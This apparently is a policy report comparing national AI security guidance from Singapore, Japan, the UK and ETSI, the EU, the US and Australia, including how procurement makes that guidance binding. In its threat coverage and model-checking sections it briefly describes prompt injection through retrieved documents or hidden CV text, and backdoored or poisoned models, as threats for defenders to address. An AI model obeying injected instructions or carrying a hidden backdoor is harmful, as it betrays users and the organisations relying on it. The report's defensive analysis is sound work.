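An executive order of 29 September 2026 required US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". NIST renamed the project on 20 October to comply, so "super" in the title doesn't mean that the overlays are for unusually powerful systems. NIST left its older publications unchanged, so anyone looking for its advice on chatbots now has to search for both terms.

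### Which attacks the documents cover

In the table below, "Controls" means the document links at least one measure to the attack, and "Named" means it mentions the attack but links no measure to it. "General terms" means the document covers the attack in broader wording. The UK Code and EN 304 223 share a column because their provisions are very similar.

| Threat | Singapore: CSA Guidelines | Japan: MIC guidelines | UK Code and EN 304 223 | EU: AI Act, Article 15 | US: NIST taxonomy, 2025 |
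|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Controls | Controls | Controls | Named | Controls |
| Evasion | Controls | Controls | Controls | Named | Controls |
| Extraction | Named | Controls | Controls | General terms | Controls |
| Inference | Named | Annex, for image models | Controls | General terms | Controls |
| Prompt injection | Named | Controls | Named | Absent | Controls |
| Supply-chain compromise | Controls | Controls | Controls | Named | Controls |
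| Denial of service | Named | Controls | Absent | Absent | Controls |
| Misuse of agents | In the 2026 addendum | Excluded | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Theft of model weights | Controls | Not in the main list | Controls | General terms | Named |

A model's weights are its parameters, and the last row concerns stealing them directly.

The table has no column for Australia because ASD spreads its advice across papers for different readers. Its data and supply-chain papers contain controls for poisoning and for compromised suppliers, and the joint guidance of May 2026 covers agents. A single mark for Australia would hide that a clinic and a bank get different advice. The table also omits NIST's Profile and overlays, which are too unfinished to compare fairly.

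Every document in the table covers data poisoning, evasion and supply-chain compromise. Researchers were studying poisoning and evasion before chatbots were common, and supply chains were already a familiar problem in software security. The documents differ most on prompt injection, denial of service and agents, which matter most to an organisation deploying a language model today.

EN 304 223 mentions prompt injection only in its introduction, where ETSI gives the indirect form as an example of how AI differs from traditional software. Under the closest provision, developers should check that a model's outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system". An experienced tester would take that check to include prompt injection, but a less experienced one could test a chatbot against the whole standard without trying prompt injection.

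The UK government tried to avoid such problems by commissioning a longer guide from a security architect. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists the threats it should help with, including prompt injection, denial of service and "excessive agency", meaning that an AI system can take actions beyond its intended scope. As with CSA's pair of documents, an organisation that reads only the shorter one could miss the attack.

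*Denial of service* is missing from EN 304 223, although the standard includes one of the main defences. Developers who offer outsiders access to a model through a programming interface have to apply controls against attacks on it, and ETSI suggests limiting the rate of access to make the model harder to reverse engineer or poison. The same limit would help against an attacker trying to overload the model, so the practical gap is smaller than it appears in the table. But a rate limit doesn't replace a limit on the length of answers, which MIC recommends.

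*Agents* are the largest gap, and timing accounts for much of it. The UK government finished its Code in January 2025, and ETSI kept almost the same provisions in EN 304 223. The six agencies' joint guidance on agents and CSA's own advice came out more than a year later. EN 304 223 does require that an AI system get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that someone assess the risk of granting them. Under another provision, developers are to manage the risk from features that a system doesn't use, such as a model's ability to read images when the task involves only text. Both provisions would help restrain an agent. But the standard doesn't cover how an instruction can travel from email to a customer database when a company connects its chatbot to both.

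The European standard, from ETSI, is stronger than MIC's guidelines on inference attacks. MIC declined to add them to its main list for language models, while ETSI names membership inference among the attacks that threat modelling should cover. ETSI also advises developers to check that people can't use a model's outputs to reconstruct private training data. A hospital with a model trained on patients' records would do better to follow ETSI here.

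Article 15 is the hardest to mark because its language is so broad. It doesn't name prompt injection, but an injected instruction could count as an input designed to make the model make a mistake. Arguably, though, a model that follows the instruction hasn't made a mistake in the ordinary sense. The harmonised standard would be a good place to settle this, because a provider of a recruitment system needs to know whether Article 15 covers hidden text in a CV.

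The mark "Controls" doesn't show that a control is effective. In the table, the ETSI document and the joint data paper would both get this mark for poisoning. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from, and recommends recording the web address and time of collection. These records help a developer check whether its data includes a poisoned source that someone else has reported. They don't prevent the poisoning, and ETSI accepts that developers will probably discover it only after training, if at all. The hash checks in the joint data paper, however, can stop a replaced picture before training starts.

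### Checking a third-party model before use

Suppose a hospital finds a free language model on a public website and wants to run it on its own servers to summarise referral letters. The model's file could contain malware, or the model could have a backdoor or be easy to manipulate. All the main documents offer some help with these risks, but they make different people responsible for addressing them and word their guidance differently.

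| Document | Who is responsible | What the check involves | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidelines, 2023 | Providers | Treat models from third parties as untrusted code | Advice |
| CSA Guidelines, 2024 | System owners | Evaluate components, for example with code checks or vulnerability databases | "Consider" |
| UK Code and EN 304 223, 2025 | Developers and system operators | Assess the risk, investigate the supplier and repeat evaluations | "Shall" |
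| Joint data paper, 2025 | Customers | Ask for a certificate that the model contains no known compromised data | "Should" strongly consider |
| ASD supply-chain paper, revised 2026 | Organisations that use AI, and their suppliers | Use safe file formats, test behaviour and register approved versions | Advice |
| MIC guidelines, 2026 | Providers | Check the model's origin, read its developer's disclosures and perhaps test it | Advice |
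| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Take measures against poisoned pre-trained components, where appropriate | "Shall" |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No particular role | Scan model files and use safe formats | Description of defences |

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore asks more firmly for checks on suppliers than for checks on the components they supply, which it tells owners only to "consider evaluating". But a hospital may know nothing about the person who uploaded a model, so evaluating the model is more useful than checking the supplier.

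Under EN 304 223, the hospital would have much more to do. As a system operator, it would have to:

1. Carry out a risk assessment that covers risks specific to AI, alongside its usual checks on outside software.
2. Investigate the supplier, if it works with one. It should also ensure that the supplier follows the standard, but this is a recommendation.
3. If the model is poorly documented or secured, write down why it chose the model anyway, for example because nobody else offers one. It would then need additional controls, and would have to share the document with the staff who use the system.
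4. Run evaluations of the model again, even if its developer has already published results.

The written justification is an especially good idea, even though it doesn't make the model safer, because someone has to compare the model with the alternatives to write it, and an assessor can ask to see it. Sharing it with staff also gives the doctors who read the summaries a reason to check them more carefully.

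The last step is weak because the ETSI provision doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result would be good enough. The hospital could repeat a public test of how well the model summarises text and argue that it had met the requirement, even though that test would reveal nothing about malware and very little about backdoors. ETSI's requirement is the strongest, but ASD's advice on safe file formats gives the hospital a more useful method to start with, at least against malware.

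The standard has a similar gap on hashes. It requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available, so that others can verify the components. The hashes protect only those who check downloaded components against them. The hospital has a general duty to have processes for authenticating its AI assets, but no provision specifically requires it to make this check.

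The UK government defines "shall" as indicating a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so it applies only to organisations that choose to follow the Code. The word still makes a supplier's claim more informative. If a supplier says it follows EN 304 223 but has never evaluated the model it builds on, the claim is false, whereas a supplier could follow CSA's advice by considering an evaluation and deciding against it.

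Strict wording is also less useful when nobody can fully meet the requirement. Another provision of EN 304 223 says that developers and operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks. No developer can currently guarantee this for a language model, and ETSI accepts elsewhere that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. An assessor would presumably look for reasonable defences and tests, which is close to what CSA and MIC ask for in softer language. Assessors will need TS 104 216, ETSI's separate specification on assessing conformance, for provisions like this one.

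The UK government says companies that only sell models or components, without developing or deploying them, are unlikely to be within the Code's scope. If the hospital bought its model from such a company, it would have to rely on the model's developer, rather than the seller, to follow the Code. The argument in the 2023 joint guidelines for holding suppliers responsible applies just as well to a hospital that buys through a reseller.

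The European requirement helps small organisations least. A physiotherapy clinic that rents a chatbot is a system operator under the standard, so it would have to re-run evaluations, probably with no staff who know how. ASD's small-business guide advises the clinic only to choose a reputable supplier and read the terms. This is a weaker check, but the clinic is much more likely to do it.

NIST's unfinished documents may eventually offer a middle course. An overlay could list the exact SP 800-53 controls that apply to an outside model, which would be more specific than CSA's principle or ETSI's provision. Organisations would still have a choice, since NIST says they can borrow as many or as few of its suggestions as apply to them.

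### Why the documents agree

Governments on three continents make the same recommendations, but many of their documents share sources, authors and even wording. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the advice is right than it would be if each government had studied the problem separately.

Many of these documents draw on MITRE ATLAS, OWASP and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore adapted its diagram of AI risks from OWASP, refers readers to the NIST taxonomy and reproduces the ATLAS matrix. The UK Code and EN 304 223 cite work by all three organisations beside their principles. Sotiropoulos refers readers to the same three for a complete list of attacks. An attack missing from all three sources would probably be missing from most of these documents too.

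The sources also overlap. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, seven of whom work for MITRE. If the finished Profile agrees with MITRE's ATLAS, this will partly be because MITRE staff worked on both. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute also co-wrote NIST's new draft taxonomy, so the British and American documents aren't fully separate either.

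The clearest link to European guidance is the joint guidelines of November 2023, which agencies from Singapore, Australia and Japan signed. The UK government based its Code on them, and ETSI based its standard, EN 304 223, on the Code. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article from a British trade association, names both the guidelines and the Code as foundations of the standard. ETSI copied the Code so closely that its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code", which makes no sense in a European standard. If an Australian official finds that EN 304 223 supports ASD's advice, that is partly because the standard derives from guidelines that ASD endorsed.

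European guidance also drew on documents from the Asia-Pacific region. ETSI cites ASD's short 2023 introduction to AI for its principles on training, design and supply chains, even though ASD wrote that paper partly for households. Sotiropoulos lists both of CSA's 2024 documents as references. In October 2024, CSA called its last guideline "Ensure proper data and model disposal", and three months later the UK government gave the last principle of its Code the same title. The Code cites no source for that principle. The match could be a coincidence, but borrowing seems more likely, since the people preparing the Code's guide had CSA's document.

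Guidance that copies from earlier documents can carry over outdated material along with good advice. EN 304 223, dated December 2025, cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been available for almost nine months. CSA's Guidelines also cite the 2023 edition, but they were published before the newer one appeared. Anyone who follows ETSI's reference will get an older account of attacks on language models, which have changed faster than most other parts of the subject.

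Five documents that recommend recording where data came from are therefore closer to one judgement that several agencies have read and accepted than to five separate findings. Their acceptance still has some value, because the agencies employ specialists who could have rejected the advice, and several held public consultations at which companies could object. However, a specialist who reads a sensible draft from an allied agency is less likely to notice what is missing than someone who writes the guidance from scratch.

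The disagreements may be more informative than the agreements. MIC reconsidered the question when it declined to add inference attacks, as did CSA when it added an end-of-life stage to the 2023 joint text's sequence of stages. Such differences are a good place to start for a reader who wants to know where the evidence is uncertain.

Experiments and real incidents are better evidence than another endorsement. The study of expired domains and NII's game provide such evidence, but only about attacks. To compare controls, researchers would need to measure how often an attack succeeds with and without each control, against an attacker who knows about the control and adapts to it. The national documents rarely include such figures, so a system owner can learn from them what experts recommend but not how much risk a given control removes.

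The documents are easier to use together because they share sources. A provider can draw up one list of threats from ATLAS and use it in both Singapore and London. But the vocabulary isn't uniform. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as one that uses specially crafted inputs, then calls data poisoning a type of adversarial attack, although poisoning works through the training data. A contract that uses the term "adversarial attacks" should therefore list the attacks it covers.

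### What each region contributes

The European standard EN 304 223 sets requirements that an assessor can check. It differs most clearly from Singapore's guidance on logging. CSA says owners "may wish to monitor and log inputs", while EN 304 223 requires system operators to log what users and the system do. Operators must also keep an inventory of their assets, publish a way to report vulnerabilities, and create and test an incident plan. These requirements come close to a minimum set of controls, which CSA's 2024 documents don't provide.

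The Europeans also pay more attention to a system's users. Under ETSI's standard, operators have to tell users where their data goes, explain the system's limitations and give notice before updating the model. This notice has a security purpose, because staff who know a chatbot has changed are more likely to report odd behaviour. CSA asks owners to consider the risks of an update but doesn't ask them to tell users about it.

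Sotiropoulos adds examples for very different organisations, including a small shop with a customer chatbot, a local council handling planning applications and a law firm that combines an open model with confidential cases. The guide also defines "regularly", which many guidance documents leave vague. It can mean continuous to weekly action for a high-risk system, and quarterly or annual action for a lower-risk one. CSA sets no interval for risk assessments, so a system owner in Singapore could use the guide's intervals.

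*The United States* has published the most detailed account of the attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they know and what they can control, which helps an organisation decide which attacks are realistic. For example, an attacker who can only type questions into a bank's chatbot can't alter its training data, but a dishonest employee of the company that labels the data can. The taxonomy is less helpful for deciding what practical steps to take. NIST intends the overlays to fill that gap, and they should suit organisations that already use SP 800-53, because those organisations could add AI to their existing security programme instead of starting a new one.

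NIST is also drafting guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft sets out a reference design and analyses the threats to it. The data centre's operator, its tenants and the model owners share responsibility, with most of the emphasis on the operator. Data centre security matters for protecting model weights because a thief who gets inside can steal them without querying the model. ASD's supply-chain paper covers drivers and hardware management, but it is for organisations that use AI and doesn't cover data centre design.

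Singapore's most distinctive contribution is taint tracing for agents, which has no counterpart in EN 304 223. The new NIST draft will probably describe more kinds of attack on agents than CSA does. A system owner could then use NIST's list to identify what an attacker might try and CSA's method to find where an attack would do damage in a particular workflow.

Australia has done the most for readers without technical knowledge. Its guidance gives a café owner nine statements to tick, while the small shop used as an example in the UK guide has to work through thirteen principles. ASD's supply-chain paper also gives larger organisations practical advice on file formats and contract terms, which would make several of ETSI's general requirements easier to carry out.

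*Japan* has the best explanation of how to build and test a chatbot, in MIC's annex and Japan AISI's guide. ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, recommends independent security testers with relevant skills but doesn't describe how they should work, as Japan AISI's guide does. A Japanese provider entering the European market would therefore already have much of the evidence the standard calls for, including test records and a list of weaknesses. It would still have to add measures that involve people outside the company, such as a public vulnerability policy and notice to users before the model changes.

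## How the guidance comes to be followed

CSA, ASD and MIC can't penalise a company for ignoring their advice on AI security, but the company may still have to follow some of it because a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator asks about it. The customer is often a government agency, so the example below follows one product through several governments' rules. Suppose a small software company wants to sell the same hosted chatbot to agencies in Singapore, Australia, Japan, the EU and the United States. The chatbot answers the public's questions about welfare payments by retrieving answers from an agency's documents, and the company rents the language model from a larger firm.

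### Singapore's certification marks

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has two certification marks for organisations. Cyber Essentials covers basic measures against common attacks. Cyber Trust is for more advanced organisations and takes account of each one's risks (CSA, *Cybersecurity Certification for Organisations*). CSA extended both marks to AI on 15 April 2025 (CSA, *CSA's Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust Marks expanded to Include Cloud Security*, 2025).

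The AI material in Cyber Essentials is mostly for organisations that use AI. For example, it helps them find out which AI tools their employees have started using on their own. Cyber Trust is more relevant to the chatbot company, because its risk scenarios include an attacker injecting malicious prompts into an organisation's language model. The company would have to consider how likely this is and what it has done about it.

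Both marks certify an organisation, not a product. A welfare agency that sees the Cyber Trust mark knows that an assessor has examined how the company manages its risks. The agency should also ask for test results, because the mark doesn't show how often malicious prompts work on the chatbot.

CSA said in its announcement that it was assessing whether to require organisations that handle sensitive data to hold the marks before they can get a licence or bid for government contracts. CSA puts this more strongly in the summary at the top of the same page, where it says the marks "may soon be a prerequisite for government contracts". The company should therefore check each tender. In *CSA Singapore Cyber Safe*, the certification firm BSI now lists separate versions of Cyber Essentials for technology vendors and for the Health Information Bill, which suggests that the marks are becoming more closely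 tied to particular buyers and laws.

Many companies can afford certification, though the cost is not trivial for a small one. *S'pore cyber-related trust marks enhanced to meet emerging risks* (Boo, 2025) reported that the technology firm Ascent Solutions expected to pay about $10,000 for consultants and auditors to renew its Cyber Trust mark for three years. Grants had covered almost 70% of the cost the first time, but the firm was renewing without one. It evidently thinks the mark is worth the money, although one firm's view can't show what most holders think. CSA's announcement gives no figures on how many organisations hold the marks or on whether holders suffer fewer successful attacks.

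Singapore's Cybersecurity Act 2018 requires owners of critical information infrastructure to assess their cybersecurity risks at least once a year, arrange an audit at least every two years and report certain incidents. These duties would apply to an AI system that is part of the infrastructure, though they aren't specific to AI. The Business Times reports that regulators in each sector also work with these owners to decide which safeguards they need for AI agents, "whether voluntary or not".

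The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) regulates banks and insurers, and in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS can consider a breach when it judges how risky an institution is. A bank therefore has a much stronger reason to follow MAS's guidance than a retailer has to follow guidance from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA).

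### Australia's Information Security Manual

The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) Information Security Manual (ISM) is a catalogue of numbered controls for protecting computer systems. ASD's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026) says that nobody has to comply with the ISM unless a law or a lawful direction compels them. Each control is marked with the kinds of system it suits, from non-classified to TOP SECRET. The controls for AI in ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) have all the markings, so they are relevant to both public and secret chatbots.

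| Risk | Controls | What ASD recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered models | ISM-2072, ISM-2086 | Store models in a format that can't run code, and verify their source and integrity |
| Poisoned data | ISM-2087, ISM-2088 | Verify where training data came from and check that it is accurate |
| Prompt injection | ISM-1924 | Examine users' prompts for attacks |
| Overloading or copying a model | ISM-2085, ISM-2089 to ISM-2091 | Hide exact confidence scores, monitor performance, and limit requests and resources |
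| Leaks | ISM-2092 to ISM-2094, ISM-2103, ISM-2123 | Restrict access, filter answers, get consent before training on an organisation's data, and delete chats properly |
| Agents that do too much | ISM-2156 to ISM-2159 | Limit tools and permissions, treat outside content as untrusted, and log every action |

ASD writes each control as a statement that is either true or false of a system, such as "Rate limiting is applied to inference queries for AI models." An assessor can check such a statement more easily than CSA's advice to "consider" a measure. But some of the statements are still vague. A very high rate limit would satisfy this one and do little against an attacker.

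The welfare chatbot also shows a gap in the controls. ISM-1924 covers prompts that users type, and ISM-2158 covers malicious instructions in retrieved content, but only for agents. A chatbot that retrieves documents and takes no other action might not count as an agent, so an assessor who read the controls narrowly could overlook indirect prompt injection. The company should apply ISM-2158 anyway. That control is well written in that ASD wants outside content to remain untrusted even after a filter has checked it.

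The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has revised its AI controls quickly. In June 2024, it added a control, ISM-1923, which recommended that developers of language-model applications address the risks on OWASP's top ten list (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024). Eighteen months later, it withdrew this control and added eleven more specific ones on developing AI applications (Australian Signals Directorate, *Information security manual December 2025 changes*, 2025). An assessor can test specific statements more consistently than a reference to a list that another organisation maintains.

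The controls for agents followed in September 2026, about four months after the joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that each agent have its own identity (ISM-2133) and that organisations keep a register of agents and what they can access (ISM-2134 and ISM-2135). It also tightens ISM-2113, which previously recommended that AI applications flag risky actions for approval but left each organisation to define which actions were risky. Applications should now require a person's approval for any sensitive or high-impact action. Organisations still have to decide what counts as high-impact, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

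The Australian Signals Directorate also makes the board or executive committee accountable for ensuring that AI is secure and under human supervision, through principle GOV-08 in its *March 2026 changes* (2026).

### How the manual reaches agencies and suppliers

The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the Australian government's security policy for its own agencies, gives the manual much of its force. The Department of Home Affairs publishes a new release of the PSPF each year. According to *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*, by the law firm Mallesons, the PSPF is mandatory for most departments and agencies. Government-owned bodies with a separate legal identity only have to treat it as better practice.

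The 2025 PSPF release required agencies to put AI systems through the same authorisation process as their other technology, even when another company hosts them. The latest release, from 1 July 2026, adds policy on training staff to use AI, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *PSPF Release 2026 now available*. The department can also issue urgent directions, such as one in February 2025 that banned products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on government systems. The department's *Protective Security Directions under PSPF* states that the head of each agency has to obey these directions.

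Suppliers come under these rules through their contracts. Mallesons notes that government tenders now often include clauses that make the PSPF or the ISM a minimum standard. Once the chatbot company signs such a contract, advice that was voluntary becomes an obligation that the agency can enforce like any other term.

Before the chatbot can go live, the agency's own staff or an assessor from the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) must assess it. According to Cybernion's *Essential Eight vs ISM vs IRAP*, cloud services that hold information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above must have an IRAP assessment, and a new one within 24 months. The company might avoid this if its chatbot only repeated published leaflets. But people who ask about welfare payments are likely to type in their income or illnesses, so the agency would probably want the IRAP assessment.

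An IRAP assessor reports on a system's strengths and weaknesses but does not pass or fail it. The agency's chief information security officer then decides whether to accept the risk. The officer can refuse, approve the system with limits, or approve it until a certain date. For example, the agency might allow a chatbot to answer general questions for a year but not to look up anyone's payments. Another agency could read the same report and reject the chatbot. This is frustrating for a supplier, but it makes sense because the agency has to deal with the consequences of an attack.

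Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 Changes* (2026) argues that adding AI to an approved system is a material change that requires a new assessment. Its author is an IRAP assessor and stands to gain from more assessments, but the argument seems right for the welfare chatbot. If the agency approved it to answer questions and the company later let it update people's addresses, the original report would cover little of the new risk.

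Owners of critical infrastructure have separate duties. In June 2026, Australia issued stricter risk-management rules for them, partly to prepare them for emerging technologies such as AI, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*. The rules also cover risks from major suppliers, so a company that sells a chatbot to a power company may have to answer similar questions.

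### What Australia's mandate has achieved

Australia has the best evidence on whether agencies follow security rules, but that evidence concerns the Essential Eight rather than AI guidance. Since 1 July 2022, the PSPF has required agencies to implement all eight measures to Maturity Level Two (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). Three years later, only 22% of entities had done so (Australian Signals Directorate, *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025*, 2026).

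The figure may understate how well the mandate worked. An agency that reaches Level Two on seven measures but not on the eighth counts as a failure. The survey covers almost 200 entities, probably including some that the mandate doesn't bind. There is also no way to know how many would have reached Level Two without the mandate.

iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD* reports that 59% of agencies had legacy systems that prevented them from implementing essential controls. Agencies kept these systems mainly because they lacked dedicated funding and workable replacements. A duty doesn't help much with either unless it leads the finance ministry to provide the money.

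Agencies rate themselves much higher. According to GovTechReview's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026), 92% of entities rated themselves effective overall in the government's PSPF report, and 79% did so on technology security. These ratings measure different things from the Essential Eight, so they don't contradict the 22%. However, the government plans to check a sample of the results because of the "optimism bias" in self-assessment, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

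None of these figures covers the ISM's controls for AI. IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* notes that ASD marks its new AI controls as not applicable to the Essential Eight, so an agency could reach the highest Essential Eight level with an unprotected chatbot. ANU Cybernetics collects individual agencies' statements about their own AI, including one from the Australian Office of Financial Management that it complies with the PSPF and the ISM. This shows that the office acknowledges the rules, but not that anyone has tested its AI systems.

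### Japan's law without penalties

Japan passed a law on AI in 2025, usually called the AI Promotion Act. Under it, businesses are asked to cooperate with the government's AI policies but face no penalties if they don't. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights, then give advice or guidance. A company that ignored the advice might suffer bad publicity, which can matter a great deal if it sells to Japanese ministries and large firms.

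The government adopted a guideline under the Act in December 2025. It is also voluntary, and much more general than MIC's technical guidelines. Developers will still need MIC's annex for details such as how to protect a system prompt.

On 14 July 2026, Japan's cabinet revised AI policy guidelines from December 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the new text calls for constantly strengthening defences against cyberattacks and for making Japan AISI much more capable. These guidelines sound more like the national AI plan that the Act requires than the guideline for businesses. The revision may lead to more money and staff for security, but it doesn't oblige the chatbot company to do anything.

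The government's rules for buying generative AI matter more to the company. Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* reports that a government council approved a revised version on 12 June 2026, about a year after the first. Each ministry has a Chief AI Officer who manages its generative AI systems, from planning to operation. The officer assesses the risk of each project with the people planning it, and sends an advisory board a report on any project that is likely to be high-risk. The officer's report includes the project's aims, the measures to reduce its risks and the plan for quality assurance.

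The chatbot company would have to supply much of this information. It could organise its answers around MIC's list of measures and include the results of a red-team test based on Japan AISI's guide. Because the chatbot is a hosted service, it would normally also need to be registered under ISMAP, Japan's programme for checking the security of cloud services before the government uses them. ISMAP wasn't designed for AI, so the ministry would still need separate evidence about prompt injection.

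### The European Union's duties

In the EU, the law sets the requirement and standards show companies how to meet it. Until CEN and CENELEC finish the harmonised standard for Article 15 of the AI Act, a company has to decide for itself what level of cybersecurity is "appropriate", without being sure that the authorities will agree.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. A chatbot that explains the rules on welfare payments probably isn't one, but a chatbot that evaluates whether a particular person is eligible probably is. The company could make its chatbot high-risk by adding a feature that looks useful and harmless, such as a button labelled "Check whether I qualify".

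The duties for high-risk uses, including this one, start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the standards were late.

A company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two. If the chatbot company has a turnover of €10 million, it could pay at most €300,000. The Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited uses of AI and have little to do with security.

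The company wouldn't normally need an outside assessor. For most high-risk uses, including this one, a provider checks its own system, writes technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system complies. National authorities can ask for the documents later. This is less independent than an IRAP assessment, although the risk of a fine gives the company a reason to be careful.

The firm that supplies the language model has different duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers of the most powerful models must protect them from attack, which helps prevent theft of the model but doesn't protect the chatbot company's software or the agency's documents.

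Today the chatbot company would probably face more detailed questions about AI security from an Australian agency than the AI Act requires it to answer in Europe, even though the Act is binding and Australia's manual is voluntary for companies in general. European agencies can still ask such questions in their contracts. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already does something similar, although the UK's AI security Code is voluntary. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* covers its suppliers as well as its staff, and uses "must" for its mandatory parts.

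### How NIST's documents reach US agencies

Private companies in the United States can ignore NIST's advice on AI security. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires federal agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards, one of which requires them to choose their controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. The catalogue therefore binds agencies even though NIST has no power to punish anyone.

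Companies come under the same rules when they sell to the government. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has traditionally based its requirements on SP 800-53. Defence contracts require contractors who handle certain sensitive information to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171.

NIST's documents on AI don't yet have this force. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attacks and defences but contains no requirements for an agency to comply with. The control overlays are more likely to become binding in practice because they use controls that agencies already have to consider, but NIST hasn't finished them. For now, an agency buying the welfare chatbot would mostly apply ordinary security controls and add its own questions about AI.

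Other offices' rules also affect what the agency can do with the chatbot. ISOO (2026), which oversees how agencies protect classified information, issued guidance in March on using classified and other controlled information with AI. Even a chatbot with excellent defences against prompt injection could be the wrong place for some of the agency's files.

### One chatbot and five government buyers

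| Buyer | What the company has to show | Who decides | How far this covers AI security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Whatever the tender requires, possibly a CSA mark | The agency | The mark covers AI risks but not the chatbot itself |
| Australia | An assessment against the ISM, by an IRAP assessor if the information is sensitive | The agency's chief information security officer | In detail, through numbered controls |
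| Japan | Information for the ministry's risk assessment and normally ISMAP registration | The ministry, with advice from a board if the project is high-risk | Partly, depending on the ministry's questions |
| EU | What the contract requires, plus technical documents from December 2027 if the chatbot is high-risk | The agency, while national authorities enforce the Act | In general terms, through Article 15 |
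| United States | FedRAMP approval or a security assessment by the agency | A senior official at the agency | Mostly through ordinary controls until NIST finishes its overlays |

The company can reuse much of its work, since a system diagram, a list of controls and good red-team results would be useful to all five buyers. However, it can't expect the Japanese ministry to accept an Australian assessment. Each government has its own paperwork. A large supplier can give this to a compliance department, but a company with ten employees may have to choose one or two countries to sell in.

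The company may also struggle to get information about the language model. If an assessor asks where the training data came from, as under ISM-2087, the company can only pass the question to the firm that built the model. That firm may refuse to answer a small customer. A government that buys a lot of AI has more influence, so agencies could ask the large model developers directly and share the answers with one another.

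Procurement rules don't protect everyone. A private clinic that buys the same chatbot benefits from any improvements the company made for its government customers, but it won't see the IRAP report unless the company shares it. Companies that never sell to governments or regulated industries may never have to answer these questions.

### Guidance or duties

Speed is a good argument for voluntary guidance. ASD added controls for agents within months of the joint guidance, and CSA published its addendum soon after. The EU's high-risk duties were due in August 2026 and will now start at least 16 months later. But agencies can issue guidance quickly partly because nobody has to be ready for it. If ASD's new controls had carried fines from the start, companies would have asked for a delay too.

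CSA argues that one set of controls can't fit every AI system. This is less convincing against a law like Article 15, which leaves the measures open and so can fit both a chatbot and a system that runs a power grid. But the openness creates uncertainty, and the harmonised standard matters so much because a company can be fined for failing to do something the law never specifically required.

Supporters of voluntary guidance also say that companies cooperate more when they don't fear punishment. Japan's law depends on this being true. It is plausible for large companies that want a good relationship with their regulator, but there seems to be little evidence on whether Japanese developers have become more secure since the law took effect. The companies most likely to cooperate probably had reasonable security already.

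One argument for duties is that without them, a company will tend to spend less on security than the public would want. If an attacker gets the welfare chatbot to reveal what people typed about their illnesses, those people suffer most of the harm. The company may lose a contract, but only if someone discovers the leak and traces it to the chatbot. A fine or liability for damages would make the company bear more of the cost.

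Buyers also can't easily tell which suppliers follow the guidance. Suppose one company spends $200,000 on MIC's measures and a competitor spends nothing, but both advertise "AI security in line with government guidelines". The careful company has to charge more for a chatbot that looks the same. Over time, this could drive careful suppliers out of the cheaper end of the market. Independent assessments help even when voluntary, provided they test the product and buyers ask to see the results.

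Australia's experience shows that a duty alone does not ensure compliance. Most agencies fell short despite having a clear obligation and a detailed list of measures. Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* also reports that only 35% of entities said they told ASD about at least half of the incidents they saw. Still, the mandate and the annual survey made the shortfall visible. It is less clear how many organisations follow CSA's Guidelines or MIC's, because neither agency appears to have published figures.

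Better evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. ASD could add questions about the ISM's AI controls to its annual survey of agencies. CSA could compare security incidents at companies with the Cyber Trust mark to those at similar companies without it. Companies that apply for a mark are probably more careful to begin with, so this comparison would overstate the mark's effect, but CSA could reduce the bias by comparing the same companies before and after certification.
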